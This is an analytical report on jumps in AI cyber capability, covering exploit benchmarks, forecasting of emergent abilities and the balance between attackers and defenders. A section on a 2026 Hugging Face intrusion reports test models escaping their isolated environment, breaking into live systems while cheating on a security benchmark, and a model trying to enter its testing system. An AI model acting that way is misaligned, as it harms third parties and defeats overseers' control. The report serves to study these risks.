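The second test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), is larger and covers more kinds of software. It contains 898 flaws from the core of the Linux operating system, V8 and 161 other open-source projects. An agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and has two hours to develop an exploit. The researchers first ran the tasks with the standard defenses off, then repeated every successful task with them on. They told Epoch AI that probably only 60 to 70% of the flaws can be exploited even without the defenses, so a perfect score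 would be about 540 to 630.

| Model | Successes through any flaw | Successes through the given flaw | Successes through the given flaw with defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The most quoted comparison, 157 successes against 15, is between two Anthropic models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was already available when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, had 54 successes. The gain over the best earlier model in the study was therefore about threefold rather than tenfold. GPT-5.5 came within 7% of Mythos Preview when any flaw counted, and it did better on Linux, with 22 successes against 12. Mythos Preview also had a file of instructions that the other models did not get.

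Persistence explained some of the difference between models. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but did worse, because it often decided early that a flaw could not be exploited. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 minutes for Opus 4.6. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving more tasks after two hours.

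### What partial credit shows

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could take over a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and that no earlier model had completed it. But the average number of steps completed rose only from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview.

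The scoring explanation predicts this. If every step carried the same risk of failure, an average of 16 steps would imply a risk of about 4.7% per step, and an average of 22 would imply about 2.4%. The chance of completing all 32 steps would then rise from 22% to 46%. Halving the error rate would therefore about double the success rate, a large improvement but much less dramatic than going from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding. With a 22% chance of success per attempt, Opus 4.6 would still fail all ten attempts about one time in 11. These figures are only a rough guide, because the steps surely differ in difficulty. The network had no active defenders, and AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

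In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had about three times as many successes as GPT-5.4 with defenses off and 15 times as many with them on. This fits the same explanation, because defenses add steps to an exploit and a small advantage at each step grows with the number of steps.

ExploitBench gives a more detailed picture because we can work out how often a model that reached one stage also reached the next:

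| Stage | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| From running the flawed code to triggering the flaw | 59% (24 of 41) | 90% (37 of 41) |
| From triggering the flaw to some control inside the sandbox | 50% (12 of 24) | 95% (35 of 37) |
| From control inside the sandbox to getting past it | 0% (0 of 12) | 60% (21 of 35) |
| From getting past the sandbox to full code execution | No attempts | 86% (18 of 21) |

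Partial credit makes the improvement look less sudden, since Opus 4.7 could often complete the first two stages. Getting past the sandbox still looks like a jump in skill, though 12 failures are too few to show that Opus 4.7 could never do it, and it succeeded on one flaw in the second set of runs. If its true success rate were 20%, it would fail on all 12 flaws about 7% of the time. But even a rise from 20% to 60% would triple the success rate at that stage.

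That stage may consist of many steps. If getting past the sandbox took ten steps, raising the success rate per step from 86% to 95% would raise the success rate for the stage from 22% to 60%. The ExploitBench results therefore can't rule out steady improvement at a finer level than the test measures. A measure such as the probability a model assigns to each correct action might show such improvement, but nobody has published one for these tasks.

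### How far above the trend

Epoch AI combined about 15 security tests, most of which measure exploit development, into an index like its general one. It used partial credit for ExploitBench and the simulated networks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. These results are strong signs of a jump, because partial credit should remove much of the effect of all-or-nothing scoring. The size of Mythos Preview's jump is very uncertain, however, because its interval is so wide.

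AISI measures a model's time horizon on security tasks, meaning the length of task, in expert working time, that the model can complete with an 80% success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single break or the start of a faster trend. It also couldn't reliably measure how far above the trend Mythos Preview was, because the model succeeded every time on all six tasks that take experts more than eight hours.

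Other saturated tests made the new model look less exceptional at first. It solved every challenge Anthropic used from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, so the score could not measure how much more it could do. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, it scored 83% against 67% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI suspects 83% is also close to the highest achievable score, because some of the test's instructions are unclear.

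There were also two versions of Mythos Preview. Some of the first comparisons used an early version whose security skills were very close to GPT-5.5's, while Anthropic gave its partners a stronger one. A newer version tested by AISI took over the company network in six of ten attempts, while the earlier version and GPT-5.5 each did so in three of ten. The newer version also completed a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do.

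In ten attempts, two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes by chance about a quarter of the time. But Epoch AI's comparison also found the later version much stronger, so further training probably produced a substantial part of the gain between the two versions, which AISI treats as a single model.

In one test, Mythos Preview did not break from the earlier trend. Cheng and colleagues had models attack simulated copies of 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model, largely because it was the only one to exploit all 12. That total was in line with Anthropic's other models since Opus 4.5, whose takings had doubled about every three weeks. But the total is a poor measure of skill because it depends heavily on a few valuable contracts.

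### Did general ability jump as well?

Anthropic also found that general ability had risen above trend. It calculated its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), mostly from internal benchmarks, and fitted one straight line to the scores of its earlier models and another to those of its later ones. It reported that the second line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on where it placed the break.

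*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains the difference. If the break comes at Opus 4.5, progress accelerates from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it comes at Opus 4.6, progress accelerates from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a 4.28-fold increase, but the trend line after the break then depends on just two models. The result also depends on release dates. The article puts the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview at about eight points in two months, or 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the model a month later, the rate would have been 32 points a year.

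The score is uncertain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. That is evidence against a lasting acceleration by April, though it is consistent with a jump in one model. METR's November assessment points to faster progress at Anthropic since then.

An eight-point gain would previously have taken about six months, so Mythos Preview was roughly four months ahead of Anthropic's general trend. Epoch AI estimated that it was seven months ahead in security, but the interval of three to 13 months includes four. The two indexes use different tests and compare the model with different trends, and they don't clearly show that security skills rose more than general ability.

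### Finding new vulnerabilities

No public test of finding vulnerabilities is hard enough to tell the best models apart, so Epoch AI counted the vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations recorded. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Many of these organizations were using Mythos Preview to check their software.

They were also searching much harder. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for the search, and OpenAI had a similar program. An increase of 262% means 3.6 times as many vulnerabilities, and an older model might have found about as many with 3.6 times as much searching. In one search that Carlini and colleagues describe, about 1,000 runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. They did not report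 what an older model would have found in the same number of runs.

The closest to a fair comparison is an internal test in which each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points to open-source programs. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, at least twice as many as Opus 4.6. It took complete control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 never got beyond the third of five levels. This suggests that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws in a fixed number of runs, though the test also measures skill at exploiting them and the runs may not have cost the same.

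Older and smaller models could do some of this work. The security company AISLE says small open-weight models recognized several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large amount of harmless code, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem.

The best-known skeptic is Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool used by billions of devices. His *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describes a scan of about 178,000 lines of curl's code with Mythos Preview. The scan report listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed". Curl's security team agreed with only one, which it rated low in severity. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

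Curl was an unusually hard test because its developers had already scanned it with several other AI tools. Those scans had led to 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year, so the easier flaws were gone. Mythos Preview still missed some of the remaining flaws. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, all of medium or low severity, that a community effort found after Mythos Preview's scan. By November, the year's total was 81 vulnerabilities.

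One scan by one model was therefore much less productive than many people searching with many tools. A newer Anthropic service had similar results in November. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities and the team accepted five, all of low severity. Most of the rest were real bugs but not security problems. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said which model the service uses, so we may learn little about Mythos Preview from this result.

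Mythos Preview may have improved most at judging how serious a flaw is. Human experts checked 198 of its other reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Cloudflare, which also tested the model, noticed few false alarms. Epoch AI suggests that being able to write exploits helps the model check whether a suspected flaw is real. This could save defenders a lot of work, even if older models can find many of the same flaws.

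### The dispute over the cause

Anthropic says the skills were a side effect of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", Carlini and colleagues wrote. The rise in Anthropic's general index and the model's ability to keep making progress for hours support this explanation. The later experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro also makes it plausible, since most of that model's gain in exploit development remained without the security material.

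The word "explicitly" leaves room for doubt, because a model could practice security tasks as part of a broad mixture of programming work without anyone intending to make it a better hacker. Anthropic describes the training data only as a mixture of public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text from other models, followed by "substantial" post-training. It attributes the gains in general ability that it can identify to human research, but it won't disclose what the advances were.

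Some outside researchers suspect that Anthropic used reinforcement learning directly on security tasks. Such tasks suit the method because success is easy to check, and Anthropic already had test environments from its safety evaluations. The gains also seemed largest in security and next largest in software engineering, as targeted training would produce. But the same pattern could come from the model becoming a better programmer and more persistent, since exploits require long chains of correct steps. These researchers have no inside information, and their theory contradicts Anthropic's account unless security tasks were a minor part of a broader training mixture.

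Others point to size and training compute. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's total computing power that the model took about 10^27 FLOP to train, roughly twice the estimate for Grok 4. Leaked information put Mythos Preview in a new class of models above Opus. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that 10^27 FLOP is about what a leading model would use if training compute kept growing at its long-term rate. If the guess is right, training compute alone explains why the model is better than its predecessors but not why it is so far above the trend, unless Anthropic's earlier models used less compute than the industry trend and Mythos Preview was catching up.

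Lee and Brumley found that Anthropic's larger models generally scored higher, with Mythos Preview first, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 behind it, and Haiku 4.5 last. Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, so this comparison uses the company's product classes to rank the models by size. Opus and Sonnet scored almost the same despite belonging to different classes, so a larger class didn't always bring a clearly higher score.

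### What each view explains

The scoring view explains much of the contrast between failure and success, especially on the simulated networks and against standard defenses. It doesn't explain why the underlying steps improved so fast. Epoch AI's index shows a jump even though some of its largest tests give partial credit.

If size was the main cause of the jump, a larger model should be able to do something its smaller relatives can't. Opus 4.7's return to the old trend fits that explanation, and getting past the sandbox in ExploitBench is the best candidate for an ability that appeared abruptly. But Opus 4.7 would also have returned to the trend if Mythos Preview had received different or longer post-training. No one outside Anthropic can tell how much of the jump was due to chance, because there is only one Mythos Preview to examine.

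Training methods probably account for a large share of the jump. The model improved considerably between its early and later versions, and Kimi's exploit score more than doubled with no change in the number of parameters. But the same post-training might have done much less for a smaller model. On the public evidence, the combination of a larger model and better post-training is at least as likely an explanation as either one alone.

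Anthropic could narrow this down without building anything new. It saves copies of its models throughout training, and it had a version of Mythos Preview in internal use by February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Testing these copies on ExploitBench would show whether the model learned to get past the sandbox gradually or all at once, and how much of that skill it had before post-training. A list of the reinforcement learning tasks would show how many involved security. As with Kimi, isolating the effect of size would also require a smaller model with the same post-training.

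## Can a jump be forecast before it happens?

A forecaster can try to predict three things about a model that doesn't exist yet: its loss, its average score over many benchmarks, and whether it will have one particular ability, such as writing a working browser exploit. Forecasters have successfully predicted loss using models trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute, and average scores are also fairly predictable. It is much harder to predict a single ability that no existing model shows. In the best test so far, researchers predicted such abilities using models trained with a quarter to a half of the compute at which the abilities appeared.

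### Loss and average scores

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately forecast the model's loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Such forecasts need well-trained small models. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, trying many combinations of training settings at each size. They found no visible law with four combinations per size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Even then, small errors grew when they extrapolated to larger models.

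*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found a law that links loss to average benchmark performance, but left individual tasks to future work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reused some of the same data and found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On some tasks, scores fell before they rose; on others, they showed no trend or rose suddenly. A law that held in one setup could also fail in another. A developer may therefore know roughly how good its next model will be overall but know little about any one ability.

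### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI also predicted how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, the set of 164 short Python problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It used the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^−k

Suppose −ln(pass rate) halves with every tenfold increase in training compute. If a small model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, the next three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, will solve it in 3.2%, 18% and 42%. An evaluator who gives each model ten attempts will probably see a jump from failure to success. With thousands of attempts on the smaller models, the evaluator can measure their low pass rates and forecast the jump.

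This kind of forecast works only if the small models succeed at least occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions, recorded before training ended, were accurate for the group in the published graph and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. However, a new ability would have shown up among the 15 problems left out. The forecast is therefore good evidence about how an existing skill improves, but hardly any evidence about when a new one will appear.

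The same report gives an example of a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested this kind of forecast on math problems, using Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They predicted the results of the model trained with the most compute from the results of models trained with less. The forecasts became reliable only when those models included one trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The error in −ln(pass rate) then leveled off at around 10%, so the forecast for a true pass rate of 5% would fall between 3.7% and 6.7%.

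They also tried replacing compute with the probability that a model gives to a correct solution written in advance. The fitted formula hardly changed even when they used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, although its predictions were no more accurate overall. A forecaster using this method before a larger model is trained would also have to predict that model's probability. The method can't be applied to an attack that nobody has yet worked out, because there is no correct solution to measure against.

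### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Scores on multiple-choice tests depend on the wrong answers as well as the correct one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how these scores are calculated, step by step, for five families of models and 12 benchmarks. A model first gives the correct answer some probability among all possible texts. The test software then compares that probability with those of the other options, and marks the answer right if the correct option has the highest probability.

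Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. If it divides the other 60% equally among three wrong options, each gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option gets all 60%, the model answers incorrectly. We could therefore forecast the 40% perfectly and still not know whether the model would answer correctly.

On a benchmark of difficult science questions, the logarithm of the probability that models assigned to the correct answer closely tracked training compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When researchers divided that probability by the total probability of the listed options, the share fell to about 40%, and scoring answers only as right or wrong weakened the link further. The Brier score, which had smoothed out apparent jumps in the 2023 "mirage" paper, did not restore the link, so a score can rise without sudden jumps and still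 be hard to predict.

A shift in probability from one wrong option to another can change whether a question is marked correct. These changes may not cancel out across questions, so averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. They found that these probabilities tend to rise with the probability of the correct answer, but vary around this trend by several orders of magnitude.

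### Fine-tuning small models to find a threshold

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the case that OpenAI had left out, in which every available model does about as well as chance. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of one task. They found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples let it appear in weaker models still. Their method works backward from this pattern:

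1. Take copies of a small model from different points in its training. Each copy has a different loss, and all of them fail the task.
2. Fine-tune each copy several times, with a different number of examples each time.
3. For each number of examples, find the loss below which the fine-tuned copies start to improve on chance.
4. Fit a curve that shows how this threshold changes with the number of examples.
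5. Extend the curve down to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains. The threshold at that point is the forecast for models without fine-tuning.

The third and fourth steps use one combined formula:

performance = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = E₀ + k × (ln D)^m

L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of examples, and E(D) is the threshold. B is the score from guessing, A is the rate of improvement below the threshold, and E₀, k and m are constants.

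Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open-weight model, then checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the best copies of the small model to see how early the method would have worked. The last column of the table converts their results into time, assuming developers' training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

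| Benchmark | Task | Compute at the threshold, relative to the models used for the forecast | Approximate notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA | Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times | 5 months |

The margin of 0.1 is wide because, under Kaplan's scaling law, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes nearly three times the compute. A forecast could therefore count as successful even if its error were about as large as the advance warning it gave. Many of the errors were much smaller. But a developer whose next model uses ten times the compute of its last one could in one step cross a threshold that this method can't yet detect.

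The researchers also tried the method on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Meta's Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of them. The researchers forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this forecast would require a larger model trained on the same data, so the result shows only that the method can produce a forecast for a harder task.

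Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. They also warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Hacking also requires combining many skills. For a dangerous ability, the fine-tuned models may be more informative than the forecast. If a small open-weight model can do something harmful after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, anyone with those examples can add that ability without waiting for a larger model.

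### Predicting one test from others

Outsiders rarely have copies of a leading model from the middle of its training. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses the test results of 77 publicly available models from 21 families. On eight common benchmarks, a single component, close to a general average, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Adding a second component for reasoning and a third for programming raised this to about 97%.

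Within each family, the components rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Some families got more ability from the same compute, but the researchers assumed that the components had the same relationship to other tasks in every family:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's scores on the three components, and the weights w come from fitting the formula to weaker models. If the sum in parentheses rises steadily from −4 to 0, the success rate climbs from 2% to 50%, with most of the gain near the end.

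Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. It correctly predicted where performance would start to rise sharply on four tasks from the 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. Forecasts from training compute alone were much less accurate. The researchers also used weaker models' results on two collections of agent tasks to predict GPT-4's, and programming skill had a large weight in both predictions. They published their formulas in May 2024, before several of the models they later tested existed. By September they had checked 20 new models, including one from Meta with 405 billion parameters, and the forecasts for the four tasks still held.

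This is good evidence that some apparent jumps are predictable, but some of the weaker models already did slightly better than chance. The formula also needs the new model's general scores, so a forecaster must predict those first. It assumes that abilities keep rising together, but Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than its general ability suggested until Moonshot changed its post-training. A forecast based on general scores would probably have been too high for K3 in July and might have missed how fast it improved by October.

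### Forecasting within a single training run

A developer can also look for early signs while a model is training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes research from 2023 that used smaller models and partly trained copies of a large model to forecast which passages the large model would memorize. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when each of many small models would learn to continue a repeated sequence. This ability depends on two attention heads. The first marks each token with the identity of the token before it, and Howe used it as the early sign because it forms before the second.

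Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random starting parameters. The models acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm gave a median of 975 steps' notice, about 15% of the run, and almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models would acquire it. The training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it mostly detected a change already in progress.

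Howe used half the runs to set the width of the forecast, and predicted that the ability would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was right for all 15 other runs. Howe then fixed the rule and published it before training any more models. It was right for all ten runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and for nine of ten with a different artificial language.

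To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn the ability, either because their training text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of these set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which the first head was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn to continue a sequence. These false alarms disappeared when the alarm required an early improvement in behavior as well as the first head, and the median notice was 1,900 steps.

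Changing the training settings caused another problem. Halving either the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) or the amount of text per step more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. Across 80 runs, though, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the ability's arrival. Howe therefore changed the rule to a proportion:

arrival step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

The ability arrived at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. An alarm at step 5,000 would predict arrival around step 5,950, and almost certainly between steps 5,550 and 6,800 if that range is right. The new rule passed a blind test on five more runs. In total, 24 of the 25 blind forecasts were correct. The corrected alarm gave no false alarms in 33 models that could not learn the ability, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be several percent.

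Howe gives several reasons why the method is not ready for the most advanced models. Researchers know which internal change comes before this ability, but they don't know which changes come before most dangerous abilities. A leading developer has one large training run and no comparable models that lack the ability, so it can't measure the rate of false alarms. Developers also change their training methods, and nobody knows why the alarm comes at 84% or whether that figure would hold for other abilities. In seven public sets of models from three families, the first head appeared before the ability. But each set includes only one run of a given model, so it can't show how well the method forecasts when the ability will appear in an individual run.

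### A forecast for 2026

Many forecasters extend a trend. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a few hours in case progress had sped up. The range from the 20th to the 80th percentile was 15 to 40 hours.

By March, METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had convinced Cotra that the forecast was much too conservative. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours at least once, and had solved four of the 19 reliably.

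The choice of trend accounted for most of the difference. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5.3 hours. After thirteen months of growth, that would reach about 19 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, 43 hours if it doubles every 131 days and 116 hours if it doubles every 89 days. METR's data supported all three rates, depending on the starting date. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human completion times barely affect these rates, but extending the trend also assumes that each doubling is equally hard, which Nguyen and Fithian dispute.

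In March, Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could still measure it. According to Faisal, METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. That is near the top of the January range, and a good forecaster should expect a result that high about one time in five. The March guess may be too high, because OpenAI had not yet released Astra in late August, and doubling every 3.6 months from then would give at most about 90 hours by the end of the year. This comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks.

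Cotra also expected METR to struggle to make long enough tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their November update that models' abilities "are getting harder to measure". Month-long projects often divide into shorter pieces, so teams of agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on much larger projects. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, but if it did, the time horizon could stop being a useful guide to what agents can do.

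### Was the Hugging Face intrusion foreseeable?

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent but did not know which model was responsible. The agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

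In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, the Indian Express reported that Google had confirmed similar incidents (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) asked whether anyone should have seen the first incident coming. According to the review, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. It concludes that the details would have been hard to predict but that the ability was no surprise. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network. Both models were also far above the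 earlier trend on Epoch AI's security index. The security testing firm Irregular had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover new vulnerabilities in widely used software. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by the same author, adds that the intrusion did not require a jump beyond what GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could already do.

This is reasonable evidence that testers had recognized the ability, but weaker evidence that anyone can forecast a jump. The author wrote the day after OpenAI's disclosure and cites no earlier forecast with a date or a probability. The tests measured models that already existed, and the public results did not cover the unreleased model. They could show that an attack had become possible, but not that the next generation of models would be so much better.

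A forecaster also needed to know whether the models would attempt the attack as well as whether they were able to. There had been some warning that they might try, too. Epoch AI points to an AISI test in which a model, accidentally given an impossible task, tried to get into the testing system and triggered a security alert. OpenAI also had warning signs weeks before the breach, some of which "could have triggered an earlier response", according to its later technical report, as quoted by Axios.

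## Misuse: do attackers or defenders gain more?

OpenAI did not want its models to break into Hugging Face, but criminals and hostile governments may want that kind of attack and can ask a capable model to help. Defenders can use the same model to find and remove the flaws that attackers need. Which side gains more depends largely on who gets a new model first and how quickly software makers can fix the flaws it finds.

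### One skill with two uses

A programmer repairing a security flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to work out what makes the program misbehave and what someone could gain from it. Their work differs only at the end, when the programmer changes the code and the attacker builds an exploit. Even then it overlaps, because defenders often write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and attackers study published repairs to learn about flaws in copies that nobody has updated.

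A developer therefore can't simply remove the dangerous part of the skill. Moonshot tried something close to that with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model kept most of its gain in exploit development.

Most developers try to control how people use the skill instead. Baptista and Chen report that the Chinese company Z.ai added several safeguards to its model GLM-5.3 to separate malicious requests from bug fixing, teaching and authorized security testing. These are hard to tell apart because a maintainer and an attacker can type the same request about the same code. Suppose one security request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks 95% of attackers' requests but also 5% of everyone else's. It would block about 50 honest requests for every malicious one. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) calls it a major challenge to make safeguards both strong and precise enough.

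Checking who is making a request is sometimes easier than checking the request itself. Anthropic lets approved security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards, and OpenAI requires organizations to register before they use its most capable models for security work. These checks work only while the company controls access to the model.

### Why a jump is harder to absorb than slow growth

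Suppose the maintainers of some widely used programs can repair 50 flaws a month. If models improve slowly and make another 50 flaws findable each month, the maintainers can keep up. If one new model makes 1,200 flaws findable at once, repairing them all takes two years. The maintainers would still have 950 left to repair if attackers got a comparable model after five months.

A jump also gives unusual power to whoever has the model first. During those five months, the model's developer decides which software makers can use it to search their own code and which have to wait. A government with early access could use it to protect hospitals or to attack other countries. When several companies improve at about the same pace, no one company has much control over who gets time to prepare.

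The software industry's customs for disclosing flaws suit a slower pace. Researchers usually publish a flaw 90 days after they discover it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The delay gives users time to update, but it relies on few other people finding the same flaw in the meantime.

### Project Glasswing and the case for defenders

Defenders have some advantages. A company can search its own source code, while outsiders may have only the finished program. The company can run a model on new software before anyone else sees it and have many people review the results. Fixing a flaw also stops every future attacker from using it.

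Anthropic tried to use these advantages in Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview before any public release. The May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries, including many in the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors.

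The update doesn't give the number of the 10,000 flaws that the partners had fixed. Anthropic has published more about its own scan of open-source software, which covered over 1,000 projects by May. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported, or 14%. The table gives later figures, through November 2, from a public dashboard by Anthropic (2026). They cover flaws of every severity and include findings by other Claude models.

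| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. The true share may be higher, because some projects repair flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review, so some are probably false alarms.

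People now limit the pace of repairs more than the models do. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report and design a fix that doesn't break anything else. Volunteers do much of this work in open-source projects, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security service, its business customers used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That was over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November.

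Outside experts have questioned Anthropic's numbers. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic says the details would help attackers until users had updated. Withholding them for that reason is sensible, but it makes Anthropic's claims hard to check.

Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked what Anthropic had released by about September. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger behind it listed only 202. About 2,500 findings had reached maintainers by then, and that number doubled over the next two months. Over the same period, patches rose by half if the dashboard was right and tripled if the ledger was, so it is unclear whether repairs are catching up.

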